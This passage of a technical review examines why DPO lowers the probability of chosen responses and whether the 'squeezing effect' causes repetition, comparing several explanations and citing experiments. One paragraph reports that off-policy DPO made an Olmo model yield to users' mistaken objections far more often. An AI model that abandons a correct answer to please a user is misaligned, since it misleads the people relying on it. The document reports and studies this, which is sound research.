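Here $S^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response, and $S^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is high when $S^-$ is long and points in the same direction as $S^+$.

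To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took five subsets of 512 pairs centred on different percentiles, and ran DPO on each subset separately. Chosen responses gained log-probability in the low-scoring subsets and lost it in the high-scoring ones, with larger losses at higher scores. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the last hidden embeddings predicted the losses.

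The experiment can't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of length. Nearly all the inner products are positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score, and high-scoring pairs often did have longer rejected responses. A longer rejected response also contributes more downward pushes. The authors did use a length-normalised score when they later filtered data.

The CHES score and squeezing are more closely related than they may seem, because both come from updates to the output matrix. In the full theorem, a coefficient multiplies each inner product between embeddings. For a chosen and a rejected position, the coefficient is the bracketed expression in the cross-context formula above. (*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) applies the same coefficients to group-based reinforcement learning.) Razin and colleagues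 found that the coefficients were mostly positive and replaced them all with 1.

When the two tokens differ, a coefficient is positive only if the overlap between the two predictions outweighs the other terms. So squeezing may account for some of the drop in chosen responses' probability that the CHES score predicts. One could measure how much by computing the coefficients for real preference pairs and separating out the overlap.

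**Gradient entanglement** is Yuan and colleagues' name for a more general relation. For one small DPO step on one pair,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx k\,\bigl(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\bigr), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx k\,\bigl(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \lVert g^- \rVert^2\bigr)$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities and $k$ is a positive step size. The chosen response falls when the inner product exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. If $g^+$ has length 2, $g^-$ has length 5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the inner product is 5. The chosen response then changes by $-k$ and the rejected one by $-20k$. With a cosine of 0.3, the inner product is 3 and the chosen response gains.

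This condition holds for any small step in any architecture, so it includes squeezing, shared words and moving features as special cases. We can use it to determine when the chosen response loses probability, but not which mechanism makes the gradients overlap.

It implies that the chosen response can lose probability only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues report is often true. An unlikely rejected response tends to have large residuals, which lengthen its gradient, so the chosen response may lose more probability in such pairs even without squeezing.

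**Near-identical pairs** are a special case that Pal and colleagues described in *Smaug* (2024). Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ by one token in the middle, using the same assumptions:

- Before the differing token, the two pushes cancel and the chosen response's probabilities don't change.
- At the differing token, the chosen token gains.
- After it, the shared tokens lose probability in the chosen response. The analysis assumes that the model predicts them better after the chosen token than after the rejected one, which makes the downward push the stronger of the two.

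A long shared ending can therefore outweigh the gain at the one token where the responses differ. Yuan and colleagues checked this by adding words to the sentiment labels. The chosen response lost probability when it was "Positive sentiment" and lost more when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". In pairs with shared words on both sides of the label, the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses opposed each other at the label but were closely aligned at many of the shared words.

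When the chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical, the chosen response can lose probability without squeezing, because DPO directly pushes down the words they share in almost the same context. But Razin and colleagues' edit-distance results suggest that near-identical wording is not the usual cause in ordinary preference data.

### SFT before DPO

*From r to Q* argues that responses typical of the reference model must become less likely on average, and that SFT makes the chosen responses typical. This does not prove that DPO inevitably makes the chosen response less likely, although *MaPPO* (2025) summarises it that way. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the first response becomes more likely even though the average log-ratio under the reference model is about −0.51.

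The argument applies to the chosen responses as a group only if the reference model's samples have the same distribution as those responses. One epoch of SFT may not achieve this. The argument also doesn't identify a mechanism, because it holds for any change to the model, including one with no negative gradient.

Razin and colleagues found that chosen words also lost probability in base models without the initial SFT phase, so SFT isn't necessary for the drop. SFT may still make the drop larger, partly by strengthening squeezing. It also shrinks the chosen response's residuals and usually its gradient, which makes the entanglement condition easier to meet.

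### Where the explanations make different predictions

| Explanation | Chosen responses that should fall most | What should gain | First differing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | Those paired with an unlikely rejected response, where predictions are peaked | Tokens the model already favoured | Chosen token gains if features are fixed |
| Embedding similarity | Those in pairs with a high CHES score | For single tokens, those whose rows align with chosen minus rejected | Chosen token can fall |
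| Gradient entanglement | Those whose gradient is short and aligned with the rejected response's | No specific prediction | Can go either way |
| Near-identical pairs | Those with a long shared ending after a small difference | No specific prediction | Chosen token gains, and later tokens fall |
| Prior SFT | Those typical of the reference model | Responses less typical of the reference model | No specific prediction |

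None of these studies compares all five explanations on the same pairs. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by three measures of similarity, but not by the starting probability of the rejected response, the quantity squeezing depends on. A direct test would compare pairs with similar CHES scores and lengths but different starting probabilities for the rejected response, and would record which tokens were most likely before training.

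Where existing results can separate the two explanations, they favour similarity between the chosen and rejected responses over squeezing. Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The chosen refusals lost probability, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When the pairs were instead written by various other models and labelled by people, the chosen responses gained probability. If unlikely rejected responses were the main cause, we would expect the second dataset to do more harm. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't measure how concentrated the models' predictions became.

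*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise links the fall to pairs that are similar by measures that depend on the model.

Interference between training pairs may also lower the probability of chosen responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair of responses from ChatGPT-4o. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. When the experiment used many pairs, updates from one pair affected related responses in others, and the paper suggests this as a possible cause of the fall. The single step didn't lower the chosen response's probability even though the responses were off-policy for the model being trained, the case where Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to be strongest. Squeezing could still build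 up over many steps. Interference can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues saw large falls when training on a single prompt.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the fall in chosen responses' probability to DPO's implicit reward not being normalised, which means the loss doesn't fully account for responses outside the training data. This helps explain why the loss allows the fall, and it is compatible with squeezing, which describes where the probability goes.

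On this evidence, squeezing could plausibly contribute to the drop in probability of long chosen responses, but it can't explain the drop for one-word responses. The rise in the most likely tokens' probability during DPO doesn't show that concentration caused the chosen response to lose probability.

### Squeezing and likelihood displacement are different things

Some later papers treat "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. Luo and colleagues, for example, say the squeezing effect is "also known as" likelihood displacement. Mouiche and Bahi instead list the fall in probability of both the chosen and rejected responses and the concentration on high-confidence outputs as separate but related problems.

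Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of chosen responses. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Squeezing is a change in a next-token distribution and is defined without reference to a chosen response.

Chosen responses can lose probability (displacement) without squeezing, and squeezing can occur without displacement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" had been its most likely word but lost nearly all its probability, which is displacement without squeezing. If the chosen response consists of tokens that are already very likely, squeezing can raise its probability. A method that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling, such as adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, therefore may not reduce squeezing. Researchers would also have to measure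 the probabilities of other tokens to know whether it did.

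## Why does off-policy preference data make squeezing worse?

Off-policy preference data can cause strong squeezing because the model being trained probably assigns low probability to the rejected responses, as Ren and Sutherland argue, and DPO's downward push on their log-probability does not weaken as a token becomes rarer. If the push shrank with the token's probability, it would barely change the rest of the distribution.

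### Do other writers' tokens land in valleys?

Tokens sampled from the model have an average probability of $C(p)$, which is also the dividing line between peaks and valleys. If another writer picks token $i$ with probability $q_i$, the average becomes $\sum_i q_i\,p_i$. In the cat example, the model's own samples average 0.434, while a writer who chose all five words equally often would average 0.20 and one who always chose "mat" would average 0.60. Off-policy text can therefore consist largely of peaks if its writer is predictable and tends to choose the tokens the model makes most likely.

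Ren and Sutherland don't report how many rejected tokens are valleys, and the number can't be determined from their plots of whole responses. In the SFT runs on Anthropic-HH, the starting models' own answers have log-probabilities between about −150 and −120, and the rejected responses between about −120 and −85. The rejected responses were thus more likely as complete texts, perhaps only because they were shorter. Counting the rejected tokens with $p_s < C(p)$ under teacher forcing would be a direct check.

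### A penalty that doesn't fade

There are several ways to penalise a token, and they treat rare tokens very differently. Minimising $\log p_s$ gives the negative gradient used so far. One could instead minimise the probability $p_s$ itself, or the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p_s)$, which is large when the unwanted token is likely. Differentiating each with respect to the logits gives the same direction every time:

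$$\Delta z = h\,k\,(p - e_s)$$

Only the strength $k$ differs.

| Quantity minimised | Strength $k$ | "mat" ($p_s = 0.60$) | "moon" ($p_s = 0.01$) | As $p_s \to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p_s$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| $p_s$ | $p_s$ | 0.60 | 0.01 | vanishes |
| $-\log(1-p_s)$ | $p_s/(1-p_s)$ | 1.50 | 0.0101 | vanishes |

With $h = 1$, the log-probability penalty on "moon" raises "mat" from 0.600 to 0.696. Penalising the probability of "moon" raises "mat" only to about 0.601, and the unlikelihood loss does nearly the same. All three updates have the same direction, so the same tokens gain and lose probability, but the two alternatives move about a hundred times less of it.

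The difference comes from the logarithm. Halving a probability of 0.01 and halving a probability of 0.00001 both lower the log-probability by 0.69, so both reduce the loss equally, although the second hardly changes what the model writes. The log-probability also has no lower limit, whereas the other two penalties reach their minimum when $p_s$ is zero.

Fading also weakens the penalty on rare responses that a developer may want to suppress. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts, a penalty proportional to that probability would have little effect. A complete response with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁶ would produce practically no gradient, so a fading penalty has to work token by token or measure the response's probability against some reference.

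DPO's weight on each pair also shrinks, but much more slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.38 after the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has widened by 5. If the whole change came from the rejected response, that response would be about 150 times less likely than before.

### The average step

The two causes meet in a single formula. Suppose we draw tokens from some source and penalise the log-probability of those that are wrong. Let $\mu_i$ be the probability that a draw is token $i$ and receives a penalty, so $\mu_i = 0$ for correct tokens, and let $m = \sum_i \mu_i$ be the share of draws penalised. Each penalised draw of $s$ contributes $h(p - e_s)$, and averaging over the draws gives

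$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \sum_s \mu_s\,h\,(p - e_s) = h\,(m\,p - \mu)$$

The term $m\,p$ raises every logit in proportion to the token's probability, which produces squeezing. The term $-\mu$ lowers the logits of the penalised tokens. A wrong token's logit falls only if the token's share of the penalised draws, $\mu_i/m$, is larger than its probability under the model.

Suppose that only "floor" is correct in the example, so the model's most likely word, "mat", is wrong. The table compares a source that supplies only "moon" as a wrong answer with draws from the model itself, where every wrong draw is penalized. The new probabilities are for $h = 1$.

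| | mat | floor (correct) | sofa | roof | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Logit change, only "moon" penalised | +0.60h | +0.25h | +0.10h | +0.04h | −0.99h |
| New probability | 0.696 | 0.204 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Logit change, model's own errors penalised | −0.15h | +0.19h | −0.025h | −0.01h | −0.0025h |
| New probability | 0.535 | 0.312 | 0.101 | 0.041 | 0.010 |

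In the first case, the penalties correctly target a wrong answer, "moon", but they make the model more confident in its top answer, which is also wrong, and less likely to give the right one. In the second case $m = 0.75$, and "mat" accounts for 0.60 of that, or 80% of the penalties. This is more than its probability of 0.60, so its logit falls. A wrong token's logit always falls when the draws come from the model, because it changes by $-h(1-m)\,p_i$, while a correct token's changes by $+h\,m\,p_i$. The most likely wrong token therefore receives the largest correction.

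Squeezing can happen even when some of the penalised words are the model's most likely word. If the penalised words are a mixture of "mat" and "moon", "mat" still gains probability, to first order, as long as it makes up less than about 43% of them.

Sampling from the model can stand in for a penalty that fades as a token becomes less likely. The model samples token $s$ with probability $p_s$, so a full-strength push each time $s$ is sampled has an average strength of $p_s$. By the formula, this average push is the gradient of the probability itself.

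### Lifting the rejected responses before DPO

If low starting probabilities make squeezing worse, raising them before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. They trained a baseline model with two epochs of SFT on the chosen responses, and an "extended" model with SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses. They then ran DPO on both models with identical settings.

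During DPO, the tracked responses lost log-probability more slowly in the extended model than in the baseline. The most likely tokens along the chosen response started with higher probability in the extended model, because the extra SFT had made it more confident. Their probability dropped at the start of DPO and ended well below the baseline's level. Greater confidence alone should strengthen squeezing, so the lower final level is evidence that the rejected responses' starting probability matters. The earlier comparison of longer and shorter SFT could not separate the effect of that starting probability from the effect of confidence.

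Ren and Sutherland gave both models 1,000 test questions and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku which model's answer was better. The table gives the share of comparisons that the extended model won.

| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the extended model was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. After DPO, it was ahead at every checkpoint. With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of each figure is about 0.016, so the result from Claude's judgments is close to a tie after two epochs, but the extended model is clearly ahead after four. The direction is the same for each judge, though the size of the difference varies a good deal.

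The comparison left out degenerate outputs, such as answers that repeat the same phrase. Ren and Sutherland write that these were less common in the extended model. If so, leaving them out understates its advantage, but the only count they give is that slightly fewer than 1,000 answers remained. The win rates therefore don't cover degeneration, which is one of the harms they attribute to squeezing.

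This is the most direct causal test of the claim, since the only deliberate change was SFT on the rejected responses, but three other explanations remain. The extended model saw twice as many SFT examples, and no control model was given the same amount of extra training on other data, such as rephrasings of the chosen responses. Many rejected responses in this dataset are also reasonable answers, so the model may simply have learned more about answering. Finally, fitting the rejected responses usually makes their gradients smaller, which, by the entanglement condition of Yuan and colleagues, makes the chosen response's probability less likely to fall, whether or not squeezing occurs. The experiment supports the view that a rejected response's starting probability affects how much damage DPO does, but it doesn't show that squeezing accounts for all of that damage.

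### Negative examples in off-policy reinforcement learning

The fading problem is easier to isolate in reinforcement learning, because researchers can keep the data fixed and change only the weight on wrong answers. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B to generate 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained the same model on those solutions, with a reward of 1 for correct ones and −1 for wrong ones, in a single pass without drawing new samples.

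Plain REINFORCE, which raises the log-probability of correct solutions and lowers that of wrong ones at full strength, improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed. By the end, the model's outputs were overwhelmingly invalid because they lacked the phrase that should introduce the answer. The model had generated the wrong solutions itself, so they were not extremely unlikely at the start. They became unlikely during training, but REINFORCE kept pushing them down. This separates the effect of a penalty that doesn't fade from the effect of training on text the model didn't write.

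Le Roux and colleagues trace the collapse to the missing lower limit. The objective can improve forever by driving the probability of any one wrong solution towards zero, which takes ever more negative logits. Their remedy multiplies the push on a wrong solution by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},\, 1\right)$$

where $\mu(y \mid x)$ is now the probability that the sampling model gave the solution. The factor starts at 1. Once a solution's log-probability has dropped by 5, the factor is below 0.01, whereas DPO's weight would still be 0.38 for the same change in the gap. On average, the factor restores the push that the solution would receive if the current model were producing the samples, except where the ratio exceeds the cap of 1.

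With this weighting, accuracy kept rising and invalid outputs became rarer. DPO on pairs made from the same solutions did much better than plain REINFORCE but much worse than the weighted method. Training only on correct solutions was stable but also did worse than the weighted method. Results were best when correct solutions had just 10–20% of the total weight, so wrong answers were useful even in large amounts, provided the push on them faded.

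Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, changed the balance between rewards and penalties instead. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline $V$ from each reward, and an answer with a reward below $V$ receives a downward push. When the samples come from the current model, the choice of $V$ has no effect on the average update. With off-policy samples it does. Their analysis gives each possible answer its own logit, and the average step is then

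$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = h\,(a - b\,p)$$

where $a_i$ is the probability of drawing answer $i$ times its reward minus $V$, and $b$ is the sum of all the $a_i$. If the update only penalises, then $a = -\mu$ and $b = -m$, which recovers the formula above.

Whether squeezing occurs depends on the sign of $b$, which is the average reward of the samples minus the baseline $V$. When $V$ is below the average, $b$ is positive, and the term $-b\,p$ pushes each answer down in proportion to its probability. If $V$ rises above the average, the same term pushes answers up, and the most likely ones get the largest push. Arnal and colleagues prove that the outcome changes abruptly when $V$ reaches the average. Below that point, the model converges to a distribution that usually covers many answers, whatever its starting point. At that point, all the probability normally goes to a single answer, and above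 it the surviving answer can depend on where training began. In a simulation with 100 possible actions and an average reward of about 0.54, the number of surviving actions dropped to one as soon as $V$ passed the average.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using samples from an older copy of the model that they refreshed every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the average reward as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower stayed stable. For a problem the model solves half the time, the lower baseline changes the weights on right and wrong answers from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. The entropy of the model's predictions also dropped at the higher baselines, as we would expect from squeezing.

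The theory matches the experiments less closely than this suggests. A language model has no separate logit for each answer, and training on one problem affects the others. About a third of the solutions in the main GSM8K dataset of Le Roux and colleagues were wrong, so the average reward was above zero and $b$ was positive overall. Plain REINFORCE still collapsed, possibly because $b$ was negative for every problem where the model failed more than half the time. Neither study tracked which tokens gained probability, so neither shows directly that squeezing caused the collapse. Arnal and colleagues give a different reason for the lower baseline, which is that a model has little to learn from mistakes it would not make.

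Two later papers interpret lowering the baseline $V$ as adding imitation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the change as a term that makes the model imitate an older version of itself, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes it as SFT towards the model that supplied the data. Lowering $V$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the log-probability of every sampled answer to the objective, including the wrong ones. Ren and Sutherland's extended SFT also raised the probability of rejected responses, but it did so before training began to push them down.

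The gain in accuracy is modest when the alternative doesn't collapse. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO off-policy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored higher on four benchmarks and lower on the three built from the AMC and AIME competitions.

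GRPO also clips its updates, so it stops pushing a token down once the token's probability has fallen by more than a set fraction since sampling. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that this clipping affects rare tokens most, because their probabilities change by larger factors. When GRPO made few updates per batch of samples, low-probability tokens produced much larger gradients than high-probability ones. With more updates per batch, which makes the data more off-policy, clipping removed most of that contribution and high-probability tokens dominated. Older data therefore do not always increase the downward pressure on unlikely tokens. DPO's loss has no comparable clipping, so rare tokens stay in the update.

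### Off-policy pairs that train good models

Squeezing does not always do serious harm when the data are off-policy, since DPO on other models' responses often works very well. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. They used pairs in which a small model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller one wrote the rejected response, and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks.

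| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | 63.0 |

The original data drew on much stronger models, used GPT-4o as the judge, and included some on-policy responses, but pairs written entirely by two small outside models worked as well. Training on pairs from the same two Qwen models raised the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

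Another of their experiments changed which response in the pair was off-policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated one response by always choosing its most likely token, and the smaller 3B model generated the other. Training the 8B model to prefer its own response pushed down off-policy text and raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to prefer the 3B model's response pushed down its own most likely tokens and lowered the score to 63.2. If how likely the rejected response was mattered most, the second run should have done better. But that run also reversed the quality labels by preferring the smaller model's response, and this evidently mattered more.

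Geng and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression, that the contrast between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Their proof doesn't cover squeezing, because it uses two classes and applies both pushes to the same prediction, which makes the terms that cause squeezing cancel.

Two of the 21 off-policy pairings within the Qwen 2.5 family left the trained model worse than before: the 72-billion-parameter model's responses chosen over the 32B model's, and the 72B's over the 14B's. Both times, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught the model to avoid good behaviour, because the rejected responses were much better than its own. The two responses in such a pair may also be very similar, and Razin and colleagues link similarity to a fall in the chosen response's probability. Squeezing doesn't readily explain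 why these pairings failed while those with weaker models succeeded, unless the stronger models' text was also less likely under the model in training, which nobody measured.

*Olmo 3* used off-policy pairs in a full-scale training recipe. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the preference data for the 7B Instruct model contains roughly 260,000 pairs. In half of them, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Most of the rest come from a pool of 23 open models. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, *Olmo 3* reports gains from SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also achieved more after DPO than directly after SFT. It needs varied samples to learn from, so even if DPO concentrated the model's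 output, it must have left enough variety.

Off-policy DPO changed the Olmo model in an unwanted way that squeezing does not explain. After answering a factual question correctly, the SFT model gave in to a user's objection 12% of the time, and the DPO model did so 32% of the time. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the Qwen3 pairs, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, it was 0.6%. Squeezing strengthens what the model already favours, whichever outside text the update rejects, so it does not explain why swapping the labels reversed the effect. The change instead followed the difference between the two models that wrote the responses, since Qwen3 32B gives in far more often than Qwen3 0.6B.

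Older samples don't always cause problems in reinforcement learning either. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) trained a model on samples from a copy of it that was up to 400 updates old. Their method beat a GRPO baseline on competition mathematics, and entropy did not collapse. On programming tasks, Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct, improved for every $k$ they tested from 1 to 256. This would be unlikely if the model had narrowed to a few answers. Their loss, like SPPO's, gives each answer a target log-ratio, so it stops pushing a wrong answer down once the answer reaches its target. Their samples also came from a recent version of the same model, so they were less off-policy than text by another writer would be.

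In ordinary off-policy DPO, then, the harm from squeezing is usually smaller than the benefit of learning from the contrast. After four epochs of DPO, the answers from Ren and Sutherland's baseline beat those of its SFT starting point in 67% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 64% according to Claude, although the rejected responses had received no special treatment. Developers also tend to use lower learning rates for DPO than for SFT, which keeps $h$ small. But squeezing can still occur when benchmark scores improve. Most of these benchmarks score one answer per question, so a model can do better on them while its predictions become more concentrated. The studies of successful off-policy DPO don't rule this out, because they did not report the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Their gains over SFT also don't show that off-policy pairs work as well as the model's own samples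 would.

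## Does squeezing cause repetition and hallucination?

Fine-tuned models sometimes repeat the same phrases, and they sometimes answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Ren and Sutherland describe both faults as types of hallucination in their abstract, but they explain them by different updates. They attribute repetition to squeezing, which negative gradients cause, and the borrowed phrases and facts to SFT, which only pushes responses up.

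### How sharper predictions could produce loops

The argument that squeezing causes repetition starts from the finding that DPO makes the most likely token at each position even more likely. Sampling then picks that token more often, so it behaves more like greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Greedy decoding tends to produce text that repeats in a loop, as Holtzman and colleagues described in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020).

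Ren and Sutherland measured only how much the argmax tokens' probability rose along the text of the chosen response. From this they inferred that the model's own samples would repeat more. They also cite Holtzman and colleagues for repetition after preference tuning, but that paper came out three years before DPO, so it can support the claim that greedy decoding leads to looping but not that DPO does.

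To see why greedy decoding loops, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 16 words and predicts each word from the previous one alone. Greedy decoding must return to a word it has already used within 16 steps, and then it repeats the same cycle forever. Large models use the whole preceding text, so greedy decoding doesn't have to loop, but a phrase that has already appeared tends to make another copy more likely.

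How long a loop lasts depends on how confident the model is inside it. If the model gives each token of a ten-token phrase a probability $q$, it completes another copy with probability $q^{10}$. If $q$ stays the same from copy to copy, the expected number of further copies is

$$\frac{q^{10}}{1 - q^{10}}$$

This is about 0.5 for $q = 0.9$, 9 for $q = 0.99$ and 99 for $q = 0.999$. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 is hardly visible in a plot of probabilities, yet it makes the loop ten times longer. Squeezing can cause such a rise. When one token already dominates, a negative step on an unlikely token lowers the log-probability of every alternative by about $h$, and a total fall of 2.3 raises $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999.

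At ordinary positions the effect is much weaker. For a 100-token response, the argmax measurement corresponds to a rise in the typical top token's probability from 0.32 to 0.53. The chance that sampling picks the top token ten times in a row rises from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 570, which is still far from greedy decoding. If squeezing causes loops, it probably does so where the model is already confident, and an average over all positions can't show how much those predictions changed.

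The sharpening must also occur when the model continues its own text. Ren's thesis gives some reason to expect this. During DPO, the most likely tokens gained probability even when the preceding text was a random string of words instead of the chosen response. Ren also trained a toy model on pairs of random sequences. The model had 16 tokens and predicted each token from the previous one. Upward pushes alone made its predictions flatter, but combining them with equally strong downward pushes made the predictions more peaked, even though random sequences contain no preference to learn. However, the toy model's features were frozen, and Ren did not generate text from it to see whether it repeated itself more.

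### Do models repeat themselves more after DPO?

Ren and Sutherland's direct evidence is two printed outputs. In one, the model repeatedly thanks the user for "using me", with a smiley each time. In the other, it asks a long series of questions that begin "What if it makes you" and often end in a different adjective, so the output is not a pure loop. Models trained with and without the extended SFT both produced such outputs, and Ren and Sutherland don't report how often either did.

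Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) report repetition rates in *TD-DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to conduct therapeutic conversations with autistic children, first with SFT and then with 912 preference pairs meant to stop the model from going along with a child's mistakes. The table gives the average reply length and the share of repeated 4-grams (runs of four consecutive tokens). SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length and uses no reference model. TD-DPO is their own method.

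| Model | Average length in tokens | Replies of 30 or more | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated 4-grams, ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.8 | 33.0% | 0.82% | 0.31% |
| SFT | 9.5 | 2.2% | 0.98% | 0.58% |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.13% | 4.34% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.36% | 0.31% |
| SFT, then TD-DPO | 7.8 | 0.6% | 0.33% | 0.94% |

DPO made repetition about four times as common in conversations designed to provoke mistakes and about seven times as common in ordinary ones. Longer replies alone don't explain this, because the original model wrote longer ones and repeated itself less. A negative gradient alone doesn't explain it either, since SimPO has one too.

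Lai and colleagues attribute the problem to the token that ends a reply. They gave each model a reference reply and measured the probability that the model would stop where the reply ends. DPO lowered this probability well below its level after SFT, and a model that fails to stop has to keep writing something. Squeezing does not readily explain the drop, because if the end token was already the most likely token at that point, squeezing should have made it more likely.

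A simpler explanation is that DPO directly pushes down the end marker in the rejected response, since both responses in a pair normally finish with it. The rejected replies in this dataset were also shorter on average (12.8 characters, compared with 16.3 for the chosen ones), which could teach the model not to stop early. Yuan and colleagues described the same problem for words shared by both responses in near-identical pairs, and here the shared token is the last one.

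TD-DPO's results suggest the same thing. In the rejected response, it doubles the weight of tokens that differ from the chosen response and halves the weight of shared tokens. At the first differing token, the upward and downward pushes are no longer equally strong, so the $h\,p$ terms don't cancel as they do in DPO, and the remainder favours the argmax token. TD-DPO should therefore squeeze more than DPO at that position, yet it produced far less repetition. It did weaken the downward push on shared tokens, and Lai and colleagues found that these tokens had drifted further from their SFT probabilities under DPO than under TD-DPO.

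*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports up to six rounds of DPO on a model that reconstructs a text from another language model's internal activations. Each round started from the model that the previous round produced. The reconstructions improved, but repetition within them grew with additional rounds. This result fits both explanations, because more training should strengthen squeezing as well as a direct push on the end marker.

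The closest match to Ren and Sutherland's account comes from reinforcement learning. When YSS and colleagues trained a model using only updates that push down valley tokens in failed answers, rewards improved at first and then collapsed. The text became confident, repetitive or generic, and their printed example of a low-entropy collapse is both malformed and repetitive. Using only downward pushes on peak tokens made the text increasingly random. The difference came from which tokens were pushed down, as the softmax algebra predicts. But neither run included upward pushes to offset the downward ones, and the comparison measured reward and entropy, not how often the text repeated.

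### When the rejected response is itself repetitive

Developers also use DPO to reduce repetition. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that reads and writes bytes. In a version that had received no post-training, 46% of the answers contained repeated 8-grams, so negative updates during post-training can't have caused the repetition.

The developers later collected 61,600 of the model's own responses and classified 11.9% as bad, mostly by measures of repetition but also if a response reached the length limit. They then ran a length-normalised form of DPO on 4,460 pairs, each with a clean chosen response and a repetitive rejected one. The share of bad responses fell to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output became three times as long.

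A much smaller run on 218 pairs increased repetition. The model ranked only 37.5% of those pairs correctly, so it had not learned to prefer the clean responses, and the result is weak evidence about squeezing.

The softmax algebra can explain why rejecting loops works. Once a model is in a loop, the next repeated token is a peak, with very high probability. Pushing down that probability raises the probabilities of the alternatives, including whichever token would end the loop. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes a way to build artificial rejected responses that repeat a passage 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The first copy may be unlikely under the model, but the earlier copies make the later ones easy to predict. Most of the negative gradient in the longer examples should therefore fall on peaks.

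DPO can thus increase or reduce repetition, depending on what it rejects. The evidence that DPO sometimes increases it is good, but the evidence that squeezing is the reason is weak. Three experiments would help to settle the matter:

- **Does sharpening cause loops?** Researchers could lower the sampling temperature of the SFT model until its top tokens are as likely, on text it generates itself, as those of the DPO model. If sharpening is responsible, the two models should then loop about equally often.
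- **Does squeezing cause the sharpening?** They could rerun DPO with a modified negative update that lowers only the rejected token's logit and leaves out the $h\,p$ term. The rejected token would still lose probability, but the others would share the gain in proportion. The two runs should be compared after the same fall in the rejected responses' log-probability.
- **Is the end marker responsible?** They could leave only that token out of the DPO loss. If the loops disappear while the argmax tokens still gain probability, squeezing is not the main cause.

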